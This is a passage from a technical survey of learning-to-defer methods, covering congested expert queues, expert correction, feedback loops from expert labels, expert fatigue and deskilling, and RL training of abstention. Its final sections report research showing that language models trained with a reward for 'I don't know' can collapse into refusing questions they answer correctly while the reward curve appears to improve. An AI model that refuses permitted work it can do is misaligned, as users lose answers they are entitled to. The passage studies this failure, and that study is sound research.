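plus terms that shrink at least as fast as 1/T, ignoring logarithms. Only the first term remains in the long run, and it matches BACID's bound with known distributions. The number of posts that enter the label queue is also limited. With three types, each with an average harm at least 0.5 from zero, and a noise level of 1, the proof allows at most about 6,300 in a million periods.

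Keeping a separate estimate for every type becomes impractical when types come from detailed features of the text or image, so Lykouris and Weng extend the algorithm to harm that depends linearly on d features and put posts with similar review times in the same queue. The bound then depends on d and the number of queues instead of the number of types. All versions assume that reviewers are always right, so they don't address whether a post should go to a fallible moderator.

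### Language models and congested experts

Saketos and colleagues also study a queue for experts who are always right, but in their setup a language model has already answered and the system decides only whether to use that answer. The system measures the model's confidence by self-consistency. The model generates 20 answers to each question, the system takes the most common one, and the share that agree with it gives one of 21 confidence levels. The system does not initially know how often the model is right at each level.

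In the experiments, the penalty is 1 for each wrong answer, 0.25 for each deferral, and 0.03 per round for each question in the queue. The best policy defers when the model's chance of error exceeds the total penalty that deferring would add, which is 0.25 plus the expected increase in future penalties from making the queue one question longer. With a 35 per cent chance that a review is completed in each round, this total is at least 0.306 even when the queue is empty, so the best policy never defers a question that the model has more than a 69 per cent chance of getting right.

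Their algorithm, KL-PBD, replaces the unknown accuracy at each level with a lower confidence bound and applies the policy that would be best if this bound were the true accuracy. The bound is the lowest accuracy that is plausible given the reviews so far. With a horizon of 100,000 questions and 80 per cent of the reviewed answers correct, the bound is 0.24 after 20 reviews and 0.63 after 200. Before any reviews it is zero, so the system initially treats every answer as wrong.

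Being pessimistic about the model makes the system defer more, which gives it more labels, since labels come only from deferrals. Suppose the system should stop deferring a level once the model's accuracy there is above 0.70, and the true accuracy is 0.80. The lower bound on accuracy passes 0.70 after about 540 reviews. Each review loses 0.10 compared with accepting the model's answer, so the total loss from learning about that level is about 54.

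This works without a separate label queue because the language model's answers don't change with feedback, so labels are used only to decide whether to defer. On Lykouris and Weng's platform, labels also determine whether to keep or remove the posts that nobody reviews, and a rule that considers only the current review misses this benefit.

KL-PBD's regret is of order K · log T / γ when the accuracy at each of the K levels is at least γ from every threshold that the best policy uses. In the worst case it is of order √(KT), up to logarithmic factors. Saketos and colleagues prove lower bounds showing that both rates are close to the best possible. Because the queue has a fixed capacity, only a few labels are outstanding at once, and the delay adds only lower-order terms. Unlike Lykouris and Weng, they compare the learner with the best policy that faces the same queue, so average regret shrinks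 to zero. But that policy uses the same confidence levels as the learner, so it is also weak if agreement among answers is a poor guide to correctness.

KL-PBD was tested with two small Qwen models on two sets of mathematics problems and one of medical exam questions, with questions drawn at random from each dataset and the answer key serving as the expert. On the mathematics problems, agreement among a model's answers was a useful guide to accuracy, and a system that took agreement as the probability of being right did about as well as KL-PBD over 100,000 questions. On the medical questions, accuracy barely varied with agreement when agreement was below 100 per cent, and even unanimous answers were right only 79 per cent of the time for the larger model and 68 per cent for the smaller one. The same system had 20 to 65 times the regret of KL-PBD+, a variant that stops exploring sooner, on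 these questions.

KL-PBD+ had the lowest regret in all six combinations of model and dataset, as little as a quarter of KL-PBD's. A greedy version that used the average accuracy instead of the lower bound did worse. It sometimes accepted a level too early, which cut off its own labels. Algorithms that ignored the queue generally did much worse than KL-PBD whenever reviews took time.

### Correcting an expert's answer after buying it

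So far, the system has used the expert's answer unchanged. In a two-label task, a moderator who is wrong 80 per cent of the time would be useful if the system reversed every answer, but the deferral loss treats that moderator as a poor choice. Montreuil and colleagues, in *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, study the same possibility in forecasting, where the answer is a number and the loss is the squared error plus the consultation fee. The system sees the outcome every round, but sees an expert's forecast only if it pays the fee.

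Suppose the system's own forecast has an average squared error of 3. An expert's forecasts run 2 degrees too high, have random error that adds 0.5 to the average squared error, and carry a fee of 0.2 each. If the system uses these forecasts unchanged, the total loss is 4 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 4.7, so it should never buy one. If it first subtracts 2 degrees, the total loss falls to 0.7.

The system has to learn this correction from forecasts it has bought. The first ones don't seem worth their price because the correction is still poor, so the system may stop buying too early.

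The proposed algorithm fits each expert's correction as a cubic function of the gap between the expert's forecast and the system's own. It mixes this with a correction fitted to all experts together, so that a new expert starts with a reasonable correction. To decide whether to buy, it estimates the loss that would remain after the best correction and adds a bonus for experts whose loss is still uncertain. It also gives less weight to losses observed when that uncertainty was high, so that early failures don't permanently rule out an expert.

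Montreuil and colleagues prove that the excess loss from unfinished corrections, summed over all purchases, grows only logarithmically. Regret is then at most of order √T · log T with high probability. It is measured against a benchmark that uses the true probabilities to choose the best expert and correction on each round, but makes both choices before the forecast arrives. The theorem requires bounded errors and a fixed linear model that gives each expert's best correction from known features. The system's own loss and the loss after the best correction must also be linear in known features.

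Once the total gain from correction exceeds the regret, the resulting system beats the best policy that uses forecasts unchanged. This eventually happens if the average gain per round stays above zero.

In tests on one synthetic and three weather series, the algorithm had a lower average cost than seven alternatives that used forecasts unchanged. Its average cost was 3.73 on weather data from Jena, compared with 4.02 for the best alternative, and 2.59 on data from Delhi, compared with 2.64. At the standard fee, however, the algorithm bought a forecast on every scored round of both series, so these results reflect the value of correcting forecasts more than any skill in deciding when to defer.

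In a further test on the Jena data, Montreuil and colleagues raised the fee in steps to 50 times its starting value. The share of rounds with a purchase fell from 96 to 0.1 per cent, and the advantage over the best alternative shrank from 0.31 to 0.01. They also added the same correction method to two simpler rules for choosing experts. Their own rule matched the better one on three of the four series and beat both on the fourth, Delhi.

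## What happens when the expert's answers become the labels, or the expert changes?

Most of the systems described so far check the expert against a correct label or a later outcome. On many forums, nobody finds out the correct label. A moderator labels each deferred message, and the next model learns from that label.

On such data the expert is never wrong. In the deferral loss, a deferred case costs [m ≠ y] + c, and if the label y is a copy of the expert's answer m, the bracket is always 0. The loss on one case becomes

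[h(x) ≠ m] · [r(x) = 0] + c · [r(x) = 1].

This is the loss for rejection at a fixed cost, where the cost is the consultation fee and the target is the expert's answer. The best rule is therefore Chow's rule, which keeps a case only if the model's label matches the expert's with probability at least 1 − c, or 0.95 in the running example. With two labels, the model and the expert match when both are right or both are wrong, so the probability of a match on A is 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86.

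| Kind of case | Model matches expert | Apparent loss if kept | Apparent loss if deferred | True loss if kept | True loss if deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| B | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.535 | 0.465 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.20 |

All three probabilities are below 0.95, so the system defers every case. Its true loss is 0.217 instead of 0.167, but the loss computed from its own data is only 0.05.

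A better model doesn't solve the problem. Even a model that was always right on A would match the expert there only 90 per cent of the time, because a correct answer is counted as an error whenever the expert is wrong. The system would therefore still defer those cases.

A consistent surrogate loss leads to the same result. When the expert is never wrong, the optimal share for deferral under Mozannar and Sontag's loss is one half, and the labels divide the other half, so no label can have a larger share than deferral. The consistency proof still holds, but it now applies to the task of agreeing with the expert.

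In the example, the model's labels at least remain correct, because the expert's most likely answer is right for each kind of case. Systematic mistakes can change the labels too. Suppose 75 per cent of a group of messages should stay up, and the moderator flags every message that should come down but also half of the rest. The moderator then flags 62.5 per cent of the group. A model trained on these answers learns to flag the whole group and is wrong on 75 per cent of it.

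### Closed pipelines with several experts

Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Designing Closed Human-in-the-loop Deferral Pipelines*, study systems in which the people who handle deferred cases also supply the training labels. Their example is a company that automates part of its hiring and has no suitable training data, so it asks its own employees to label the first applications. The system gives the classifier and each expert a weight that depends on the input, picks one or more of them according to these weights, and takes the majority answer as the label. Training then raises the weight of those who agreed with the label and lowers the weight of those who disagreed.

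Keswani and colleagues show how bias persists through this process. Suppose a share α of the experts, more than half, are biased against group 0, and the rest are biased against group 1. Each expert guesses on the group they are biased against, and so is right half the time, but is always right on the other group. If the system starts by picking one expert at random, its expected accuracy is α + 0.5(1 − α) on group 1 and (1 − α) + 0.5α on group 0, a gap of α − 0.5. If three of four experts are biased against group 0, the accuracies are 0.875 and 0.625, and the gap is 0.25.

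They prove that training does not reduce this gap in expectation. For example, when a message from group 0 arrives, the system picks one of the four experts and uses its answer as the label, so that expert always matches the label. Suppose training then raises that expert's weight by 0.04 and takes this amount equally from the other three. If the system picked the unbiased expert, which happens a quarter of the time, the system's accuracy on group 0 rises by 0.02. If it picked a biased one, accuracy falls by 0.0067. The expected change is 0.25 × 0.02 − 0.75 × 0.0067 = 0.

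A single run can still drift toward relying on one expert for reasons unrelated to accuracy. If an expert's weight rises by chance, the system picks that expert more often, and each pick raises the weight again.

Keswani and colleagues propose starting with prior information about which expert suits which kind of input, such as whether a moderator writes in the dialect of a post. In one method, Strict-Matching, this information sets the starting weights and training then continues as before. In the other, Smooth-Matching, the system mixes the prior with the learned weights and gradually reduces the prior's share. After t cases that share is T/(t + T), so with T = 500 it is one half after 500 cases and one tenth after 4,500.

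The prior doesn't have to be perfect. If it gives biased experts a fifth of the weight of unbiased ones, the starting gap in the four-expert example falls from 0.25 to 0.16. Training can also identify an always-accurate expert whom the prior underrated, but the theorem requires that accurate experts start with more than half of the total weight. With 40 experts, a classifier and committees of five, the underrated expert also needs a starting weight above about 0.0125, roughly half of an equal share.

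In a simulation with two experts, each reliable on a different cluster of points, Strict-Matching reached an accuracy of 0.92 with a weak prior that favoured the right expert by 0.6 to 0.4. With an uninformative prior it reached 0.60, the same as choosing between the two experts at random. Smooth-Matching reached at most about 0.75.

The other test used about 25,000 Twitter posts in two dialects, with 40 simulated experts in place of real moderators. Thirty were better at standard English and 10 were better at African-American English. With a prior that identified only two suitable experts for each dialect, overall accuracy was 0.82 for Strict-Matching and 0.83 for Smooth-Matching, compared with 0.79 for random committees of five. The accuracy gap between dialects fell from 0.21 with random committees to 0.16 with Strict-Matching and 0.18 with Smooth-Matching. But the reported accuracy is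 higher on African-American English, where most of the experts should do worse. Given the experts' stated error rates, random committees should be right on about 66 per cent of those posts and 88 per cent of the others. The reported figures are nearly the reverse, so the groups may be swapped somewhere in the paper. The gain in overall accuracy is also uncertain, because the spread between runs was as high as 0.06.

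### Evidence that breaks the circle

No amount of data from a single expert can reveal that expert's errors. A designer needs evidence that doesn't pass through the same person.

The most direct source of correct labels is an audit, in which someone more reliable than the expert labels a random sample of cases. The sample can be small where one decision is clearly better than the other. In the running example, about 24 audited C cases put the estimated saving from deferral two standard errors above zero, and about 55 audited A cases do the same for the saving from keeping them. B would take about 600, but a wrong decision there costs only 0.05 per case.

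Later outcomes can serve the same purpose, as when a patient's recovery or relapse settles a disputed diagnosis. They don't work when the decision prevents the outcome from being observed, as happens with selective labels.

A second expert can help even without being more accurate than the first. Suppose the training labels come from a second moderator who is as accurate as the first and makes errors independently. Both the model and the first moderator then look worse than they are, but the comparison between them is fair. On C, the model disagrees with the label 46.5 per cent of the time and the first moderator 25.5 per cent. After adding the fee, deferring appears to have a lower loss by 0.16. On A and B, keeping appears to have a lower loss by 0.09 and 0.05, so the system finds the best rule.

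Noise in the second moderator's answers shrinks the measured difference between the model and the first moderator from 0.30 to 0.21 on C, while the fee stays the same. A designer would therefore defer too little when the true saving is only slightly larger than the fee.

Whether experts err independently matters more than how many there are. If two equally accurate moderators err independently and agree on 74.5 per cent of C cases, each must be right on 85 per cent of them. If they misread the same dialect in the same way, they agree more often and look more accurate than they are. In Keswani and colleagues' example, most of the experts share a bias, so a majority vote doesn't remove it.

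### Labels from people who have seen the model's answer

The labels can also depend on the model if people see its suggestion before they decide. Sühr, Samadi and Farronato (2024), in *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration*, describe a company that trains each new model on decisions people made with help from the previous one. The next model is better if people improve on the suggestions and worse if they make them worse. Quality stops changing when people do neither. This can happen at several levels of quality, and the starting model can determine which one the company reaches. Without the true answers, the company can't tell whether its models are improving or declining, because it measures each one by its agreement with people.

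In a study of 1,408 participants, Sühr and colleagues tested how people respond to models of different quality. Each participant solved ten knapsack problems. The task is to choose items with the highest total value within a weight limit, so the best answer is known. Participants improved on the models' suggestions at many levels of model quality, but sometimes submitted a worse answer than the one they had been shown. Paying them for performance made no detectable difference. From these responses, the researchers estimate that repeated retraining would settle at about 92 per cent of the maximum value. The estimate assumes that each new model learns the human answers perfectly, and the researchers did not run the full sequence of retraining.

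For medicine, they recommend having outside experts confirm diagnoses or following up with patients, and at a minimum training only on decisions that are probably correct. But those decisions may come mostly from easy cases.

### Stable rules and best rules

A rule that retraining leaves unchanged isn't necessarily the best one. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies models whose predictions influence the outcomes they predict. For example, a bank that rates a borrower as risky may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A model is performatively stable if it has the lowest loss on the data that arise while it is in use, so retraining on those data gives the same model again. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss when each model is evaluated on the data that would arise from its own use.

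A simple example shows the difference. A coin has a feature X, which is +1 or −1, and the model predicts heads with probability 1/2 + θX. The true probability is 1/2 + μX + εθX, so the prediction shifts it by εθX. Each retraining replaces θ with μ + εθ, and θ converges to μ/(1 − ε). With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, this is about 0.222, and the predictions match the true probabilities. However, squared loss is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.25. When X = +1, that model predicts 0.75 and the true probability is 0.725, but the exaggerated prediction makes the coin more predictable, which lowers the loss by more than the error raises it.

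The same distinction applies to deferral. Suppose the moderator's error on every kind of case rises by s when the system defers a share s of all cases. The error on C is then 0.15 + s, and the fee brings the cost of deferring a C case to 0.20 + s. We chose a steep slope to make the effect easy to see.

| Share of all cases deferred (all of them C) | Moderator's error on C | Cost of deferral on C | Average loss |
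|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.150 | 0.200 | 0.250 |
| 1/8 | 0.275 | 0.325 | 0.234 |
| 1/4 | 0.400 | 0.450 | 0.250 |
| 1/3 | 0.483 | 0.533 | 0.278 |

If the system has deferred very little, the moderator is still accurate, so the retrained system defers all of C. The moderator's error then rises to 0.483, the loss from deferring exceeds the model's error of 0.45, and the next retrained system defers nothing. The system alternates between these two rules, and its average loss is 0.264, worse than if it never deferred. Perdomo and colleagues give a similar example in which retraining alternates forever between two predictions and no stable model exists.

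A stable rule exists here if the system can choose at random which cases in C to defer. It defers three quarters of C, or a quarter of all cases. The loss from deferral is then exactly 0.45, so no retrained rule would look better. But the overall loss is the same as without a moderator.

The best rule defers only half as many cases as retraining does. Deferring one more case adds a loss of 0.20 + s on that case and another s by raising the error on the other deferred cases. Deferral is worthwhile until 0.20 + 2s reaches 0.45, at s = 1/8. Retraining defers too many cases because it treats the moderator's current accuracy as fixed. A designer who knew how fast the moderator's error rises with s could correct for this by adding 0.125 to the fee.

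The problem shrinks when the slope is gentler. If the moderator's error rises by less than 0.375 times s, deferring all of C is the best rule, and retraining reaches it. For slopes between 0.375 and 0.75, retraining still settles on deferring all of C, but deferring fewer cases would be better. Above 0.75, retraining alternates instead of settling.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if ε < γ/β, where ε limits how far the data move when the model's parameters change, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and β limits how fast its slope changes. Under a related condition, the distance between a stable and an optimal model is at most 2Lε/γ, where L limits how fast the loss changes with the data. These theorems don't cover the example, because the deferral loss has no curvature and a small change in an estimated error can send a whole kind of case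 to the moderator. Replacing the deferral loss with a convex surrogate such as the softmax loss isn't enough, because Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail without a minimum curvature. A penalty on large weights can supply that curvature.

In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) warn that stable models can be far from optimal. They identify conditions under which the loss stays convex when it includes the model's effect on the data, so that a designer can minimise it directly. For deferral, the designer must learn how the expert's accuracy changes with the number of cases the expert receives, which requires trying different numbers.

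### Experts who tire

Perdomo and colleagues assume that a given model produces the same data whenever it is in use. Experts who get tired don't fit this assumption, because their accuracy depends on the work they have already done.

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) models the expert's accuracy as depending on how many cases have been deferred so far in a session. Accuracy rises during a warm-up and then falls along an S-shaped curve as the expert tires. Cases that the model keeps do not add to fatigue. In one of the paper's example settings, with a session of 200 cases, accuracy rises from 0.90 to 1.00 over the first 10 deferred cases, drops to 0.85 after 75 and levels off near 0.70.

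Deferring one message affects the value of deferring later ones. Suppose deferring the current message would save 0.10 expected errors and deferring the next would save 0.30, but each deferral lowers the moderator's accuracy on the next message by 0.25. Deferring both saves 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15, while deferring only the second saves 0.30. A rule based only on the current message defers both.

Zhang and colleagues therefore use reinforcement learning to train a policy that takes the input and the current workload into account. Training adjusts penalties to keep the share of deferred cases within set limits. They compare methods by the area under the curve of accuracy against coverage, on a scale of 0 to 100. On CIFAR-100 their policy scored 74.0, compared with 71.0 for the best method that assumes a constant expert. On the three other image datasets it led by 0.9 to 1.5 points.

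The advantage depends on how quickly the expert tires. When trained for each pattern of fatigue on CIFAR-100, the policy beat the best alternative by 0.8 points with an expert who stayed accurate, 3.8 with normal fatigue and 5.0 with rapid fatigue. The experts were simulated to follow the assumed fatigue curves, make mistakes regardless of the image and tire equally from easy and hard cases. Zhang and colleagues also tested a pattern from a 1997 study in which radiologists' recall on mammograms fell from 78 to 66 per cent over 100 readings. Their policy did best with that pattern too, but the experts were still simulated and the images were of colon tissue.

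An expert's accuracy can also change with the time of day. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, fell from 82.7 per cent in the early morning to 71.7 per cent in the late morning. They let the expert's accuracy vary with a case's position in the session, regardless of how many cases the system has deferred. The best rule then compares the model's accuracy with the expert's at that moment. Because deferral doesn't change the expert in this setting, a rule that is best at each moment is also best overall.

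Mou and colleagues train a network that receives the image and the expert's most recent known result, right or wrong. The network sees the expert's result only after a deferral. They simulated experts on CIFAR-10 from the accuracy curves of three real annotators. Compared with a system that ignored time, accuracy rose from 90.4 to 93.7 per cent for the annotator with a sharp late decline, and from 93.9 to 94.8 per cent for the annotator with the smallest gain. Replaying the annotators' real answers gave similar gains, but with only 200 answers per annotator, the smallest gain was within the noise.

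Most of the improvement came from learning the usual pattern over a session. Removing all feedback about the expert reduced the improvement by at most 0.36 percentage points. Feedback helped more when the expert departed from the pattern, adding up to 0.58 points during an unexpected drop in the expert's accuracy. Mou and colleagues point out that a system that rarely defers can't detect when an expert recovers, and they suggest deferring occasionally to check.

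### Experts who lose practice

An expert who handles too few cases can also lose skill. The available evidence comes from colonoscopy, where software marks possible polyps on the screen while the doctor works. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, Budzyń and colleagues compared unassisted procedures by 19 experienced doctors in Poland before and after the software came into routine use. Across 1,443 procedures, the share in which the doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The study had no randomised control group and covered only three months before and three months after, so changes in patients or season could explain some of the fall.

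*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss in Norway. The study followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after use of the software, and recorded how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. The seven less experienced doctors' rates were 31.9 per cent before, 39.5 per cent during and 36.3 per cent after, but the difference between the first and last phases disappeared after adjustment for patients and other factors. The six experienced doctors' rates were 28.3, 26.7 and 27.2 per cent.

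The two results conflict less than they seem to. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the 95 per cent interval for the odds ratio between the first and last phases is 0.76 to 1.12. The lower end corresponds to a fall from 28.3 to about 23 per cent, close to the Polish result. Some of the less experienced doctors also did fewer than 30 procedures in the last phase. Neither study tested deferral, since the doctors still examined every patient. An expert who receives only deferred cases sees fewer cases and a different mix, so the effect on skill could be larger or smaller.

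If skill does depend on practice, a system can have two stable rules. Suppose the moderator's error on C is 0.15 with regular practice and 0.45 without it. A system that defers all of C keeps the moderator in practice, and its loss is 0.167. For a system that defers nothing, starting to defer C would give an expected loss of 0.50 on those cases, which is higher than the model's error. The system is therefore right to keep them given the moderator's current skill, but its loss stays at 0.25.

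To find the better rule, the system has to defer enough cases for long enough to restore the moderator's skill. A few random deferrals would correct a false belief about an expert whose skill was fixed, but here they would only show that the moderator is now wrong 45 per cent of the time. If restoring the skill takes 500 C messages, the extra loss is at most 0.05 × 500 = 25. The loss on each later C message is then 0.25 lower, which makes up for the extra loss after about 100 more messages.

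## What happens when deferring is an action rewarded in reinforcement learning?

The feedback described so far works through the training data or the expert. In reinforcement learning, a hand-off can also change the model directly, because it is a rewarded action. Developers now train language models with a score of +1 for a right answer, −L for a wrong one and 0 for "I don't know". *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) links this practice to an argument by Kalai and others (2025) that ordinary right-or-wrong grading rewards confident guessing. A model that maximises the new score answers when its chance of being right exceeds L/(1 + L), the threshold derived earlier, but training may not produce such a model.

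### The reward for a hand-off is a deferral cost

Suppose a hand-off earns a fixed reward d instead of 0. Answering then has to score more than d on average, so a model that is right with probability p should answer when

p > (L + d)/(1 + L).

This is Chow's rule with a rejection cost of (1 − d)/(1 + L). At L = 4.5, the confidence threshold for answering is 0.818 when d = 0 and 0.909 when d = 0.5. Once d exceeds 0.725, the model should defer even on A cases.

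Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) define the abstention reward in *Knowing When to Quit* as the value of whatever happens next, such as an answer from a human expert or a more capable model. To represent a particular expert, a designer can score the expert's answer the same way as the model's and subtract the consultation fee. The fee of 0.05 in the running example becomes 0.05 × 5.5 = 0.275 on this scale.

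| Kind of case | Model answers | "I don't know" | Hand-off, with credit for the expert's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.725 | 0 | 0.175 |
| B | −0.375 | 0 | −0.650 |
| C | −1.475 | 0 | −0.100 |
| Average | −0.375 | 0 | −0.192 |

If the model can only answer or abstain, it should answer A and abstain on the rest, for an average score of 0.242. If it can only answer or hand over, the best rule is again to hand over only C, for an average of 0.083. With all three options, it should answer A and abstain on the rest, because the fee brings the value of the expert's answer on C slightly below zero.

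Changing how the model gets credit changes which cases it should hand over. If every hand-off earns the expert's average, −0.192, the model should hand over B as well. It should also hand over B if it gets credit for the expert's right answers but no penalty for the wrong ones, since a hand-off then earns 0.625 on A, 0.475 on B and 0.575 on C after the fee. Also removing the fee makes handing over every case the best policy.

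### The gate between answering and abstaining

Che and colleagues separate the decision to answer from the content of the answer. In their analysis, the model has a gate score v for each question and answers with probability σ(v), where σ is the logistic function. If answering has an expected score of m, the expected reward is σ(v) · m. Training changes v in proportion to the slope of this reward:

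σ(v)(1 − σ(v)) · m.

The saturation factor, σ(v)(1 − σ(v)), is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, about 0.01 when it answers 1 per cent of the time and about 0.0001 when it answers 0.01 per cent. A model that almost never answers receives almost no reward for answering, so it learns slowly even on A questions, where answering is the better choice.

Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the current model's probabilities and the starting model's. It looks like a safeguard against a model that stops answering. But the slope of the divergence with respect to the answer probability is v − v₀, where v₀ is the starting gate score, and the answer probability itself changes with v at a rate equal to the saturation factor. The total push on the gate is therefore

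σ(v)(1 − σ(v)) · [m − β(v − v₀)].

The same saturation factor multiplies the reward and the penalty, so both shrink as the model stops answering. Suppose the starting model answers 88 per cent of questions, which gives v₀ ≈ 2, and β is 0.001. When the answer rate has fallen to 0.01 per cent, v is about −9.2. The penalty then contributes 0.011 inside the bracket, and the saturation factor reduces this to about 0.000001.

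The penalty for always abstaining is also small. The divergence between a model that always abstains and one that answers 88 per cent of the time is −ln(0.12) = 2.1, so at β = 0.001 the penalty is 0.002. In the running example, always abstaining raises the average score from 0.88 × (−0.375) = −0.33 to 0. The penalty would outweigh this gain only if β were above about 0.16. Che and colleagues put the usual range of β at 0.001 to 0.05.

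Reversing the divergence would fix this. It would then measure how far the starting model's probabilities are from the current model's, and would grow without limit as the answer rate approached zero. Adding a bonus for randomness to the reward, which is also common, doesn't help, because the bonus's slope contains the saturation factor too.

### Three conditions for collapse

In the setting that Che and colleagues analyse, a model drifts towards abstaining on everything only if three conditions hold together:

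- Answering every question has a negative expected score, which means that the model's average accuracy is below L/(1 + L). In the running example, the average accuracy is 0.75 and the threshold is 0.818. At L = 1 the threshold is 0.5, and this condition fails.
- Questions share the parameters of the gate, and the gate reads the model's confidence on a bounded scale. Training on one question then also changes how often the model answers others.
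- Abstaining is an action that the model can choose during training.

If each question instead has its own free gate parameter, training reaches Chow's rule. The push on the gate is zero when m = β(v − v₀), so each gate score settles at v₀ + m/β. With the numbers above, the scores are 727 on A, −373 on B and −1,473 on C, so the model answers A and abstains on B and C. At a positive β, the model decides wrongly only on questions very close to the threshold. Here, it wrongly answers questions where its accuracy is less than 0.0004 below 0.818.

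The extreme case of sharing is a single gate score for all questions. The pushes from A, B and C then average −0.375, and the model answers all three kinds less often. Once the answer rate P is small, and if we ignore the penalty, it changes at a rate of

dP/dt = −0.375 · P²,

so after t units of training P is about 1/(0.375t) and the average reward is about −1/t. After 1,000 units, the model answers about 0.27 per cent of questions and its average reward is −0.001. The reward has risen the whole time, so a developer who watches only the reward curve sees steady improvement. But the model has given up the 0.242 that it could earn by answering A.

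Che and colleagues prove a similar result for a gate with four parameters, which can learn to tell questions apart. Under conditions developers can check from training logs, the average reward rises to zero no faster than 1/(t log² t) and no slower than 1/t, up to constant factors.

The model sometimes starts answering again. In the running example, answering has a positive average score once the model is more than 2.6 times as likely to answer an A question as a B or C question, because 2.6 × 0.725 is greater than 0.375 + 1.475. At low answer rates, a gap of only 0.94 between the gate scores is enough, but the saturation factor also slows the growth of this gap. In one simulation at L = 4.5, the average reward turned positive after about 11,500 units of training, but a deployed model that always picks its likelier action would have started answering again only after about 33,000. With a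 weaker or a stronger confidence signal, such a model still hadn't started answering again after 10 million units.

Those simulations used two types of question, which the model answered correctly 90 and 20 per cent of the time, and gave it a noisy signal of which type it faced. At L = 4.5 with a strong signal, the best policy answers 46.9 per cent of questions and scores 0.199. But after 10,000 units of training with the KL penalty, the deployed model answered no questions, whether the signal was weak, medium or strong. It matched the best policy at L = 1, where answering every question has a positive score. A gate with an unbounded confidence scale also recovered the best policy.

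Replacing the KL penalty with a penalty on the distance between the old and new parameters fixed the problem for the medium and strong signals but not for the weak one. Theoretical analyses sometimes approximate the KL penalty with the parameter penalty, so they would understate the risk.

### How group normalisation changes the penalty

The analysis so far assumes that training follows the gradient of the expected reward. Many developers instead use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples a group of G responses to the same question. GRPO calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the response's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The advantage determines how much training raises or lowers the probability of that response.

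Suppose the model rarely answers a question, so that a group contains one answer with reward r and G − 1 abstentions with reward 0. The average is r/G, and the standard deviation is the size of r times √(G − 1)/G. The answer's advantage is therefore

+√(G − 1) if it is right, and −√(G − 1) if it is wrong.

The size of r cancels out, so in a group of eight, a right answer gets +2.65 and a wrong one −2.65, whether L is 1 or 4.5. The expected push on the gate is proportional to 2p − 1, which is positive when p is above 0.5. The designer set a threshold of 0.818, but when answers are rare, training effectively uses 0.5.

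The model may not end up answering every question above 0.5, because the penalty has more effect again when answers become common. For large groups, Che and colleagues find that a model with a free gate parameter per question and no KL penalty never answers questions below 0.5, always answers those above 0.818, and answers those in between at a rate proportional to 1/G. The group size, not L, therefore determines how often it answers the questions in between.

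We can calculate the result for the running example by summing over all possible groups of eight at L = 4.5. On A and B, training pushes the model towards answering whatever its current answer rate, so it ends up always answering both. On C, the push changes sign at an answer rate of about 10 per cent, and the model settles there. Its average score is 0.07, compared with 0.242 for answering only A.

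When all three kinds share one gate score, groups of eight push the model towards answering everything, which scores −0.375. In this example, normalisation therefore keeps the model from collapsing to a state where it stops answering, but causes the opposite failure. It wouldn't prevent that collapse on questions the model mostly gets wrong, because when answers are rare, an average accuracy below 0.5 still pushes a shared gate score down.

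While answers are still common, normalisation keeps the intended threshold but can speed up a collapse. In large groups, the average reward approaches zero as 1/t² instead of 1/t. Subtracting the other responses' average reward without dividing by the standard deviation avoids both effects.

Some training systems discard groups in which every response earned the same reward and sample new ones, but this doesn't prevent a collapse. At an answer rate of 0.1 per cent, 99.2 per cent of groups of eight contain no answer, so the system would have to sample about 125 times as many responses to fill a batch. Che and colleagues prove that the expected push per sampled response stays the same. The KL penalty gets weaker, because training applies it once per update and there are fewer updates per response.

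### Experiments on language models

Che and colleagues tested their predictions on Qwen2.5, a family of open language models, using short factual questions. In the simpler test, they trained only a four-parameter gate that read one fixed number from the 1.5-billion-parameter model. As predicted, when answers were rare, the push on the gate was the same for L = 1, 4 and 9. They also predicted that the answer rate below which this happens would be about four times as high with groups of 64 as with groups of 256, and they measured a ratio of 3.79.

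They then trained all the model's parameters at L = 4.5. The first word of each response had to be one of two symbols, one for answering and one for refusing, so the researchers could read the exact probability of answering. On 80 per cent of the training questions, the model was right 15 to 35 per cent of the time, and on the other 20 per cent it was right at least 90 per cent of the time. If we take the two accuracies as 0.25 and 0.95, answering everything scores about −2.4, and answering only the easier questions scores about 0.15.

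The researchers tracked 500 held-out questions of the easier type. In all three runs, the median answer probability on these questions fell from 1.000 to below 0.01 within ten updates and was at most 0.00002 by update 8,000. The model still knew the answers, since it was right 94 to 97 per cent of the time when forced to answer. The researchers also checked each question with 256 forced answers at several points in training. At every check, between 432 and 461 of the 500 questions, depending on the run, had an accuracy reliably above the threshold.

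A control run used the same questions and random numbers but ignored the rewards on the harder questions, while keeping their KL penalty. Its median answer probability stayed at 1.000, which is good evidence that the rewards on the harder questions made the model stop answering the easier ones, through shared parameters. At the end of training, the reward gradient on a fixed test batch was zero in the collapsed models and 108 in the control. The gradient of the KL penalty on the gate was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, so the penalty wasn't pulling the model back.

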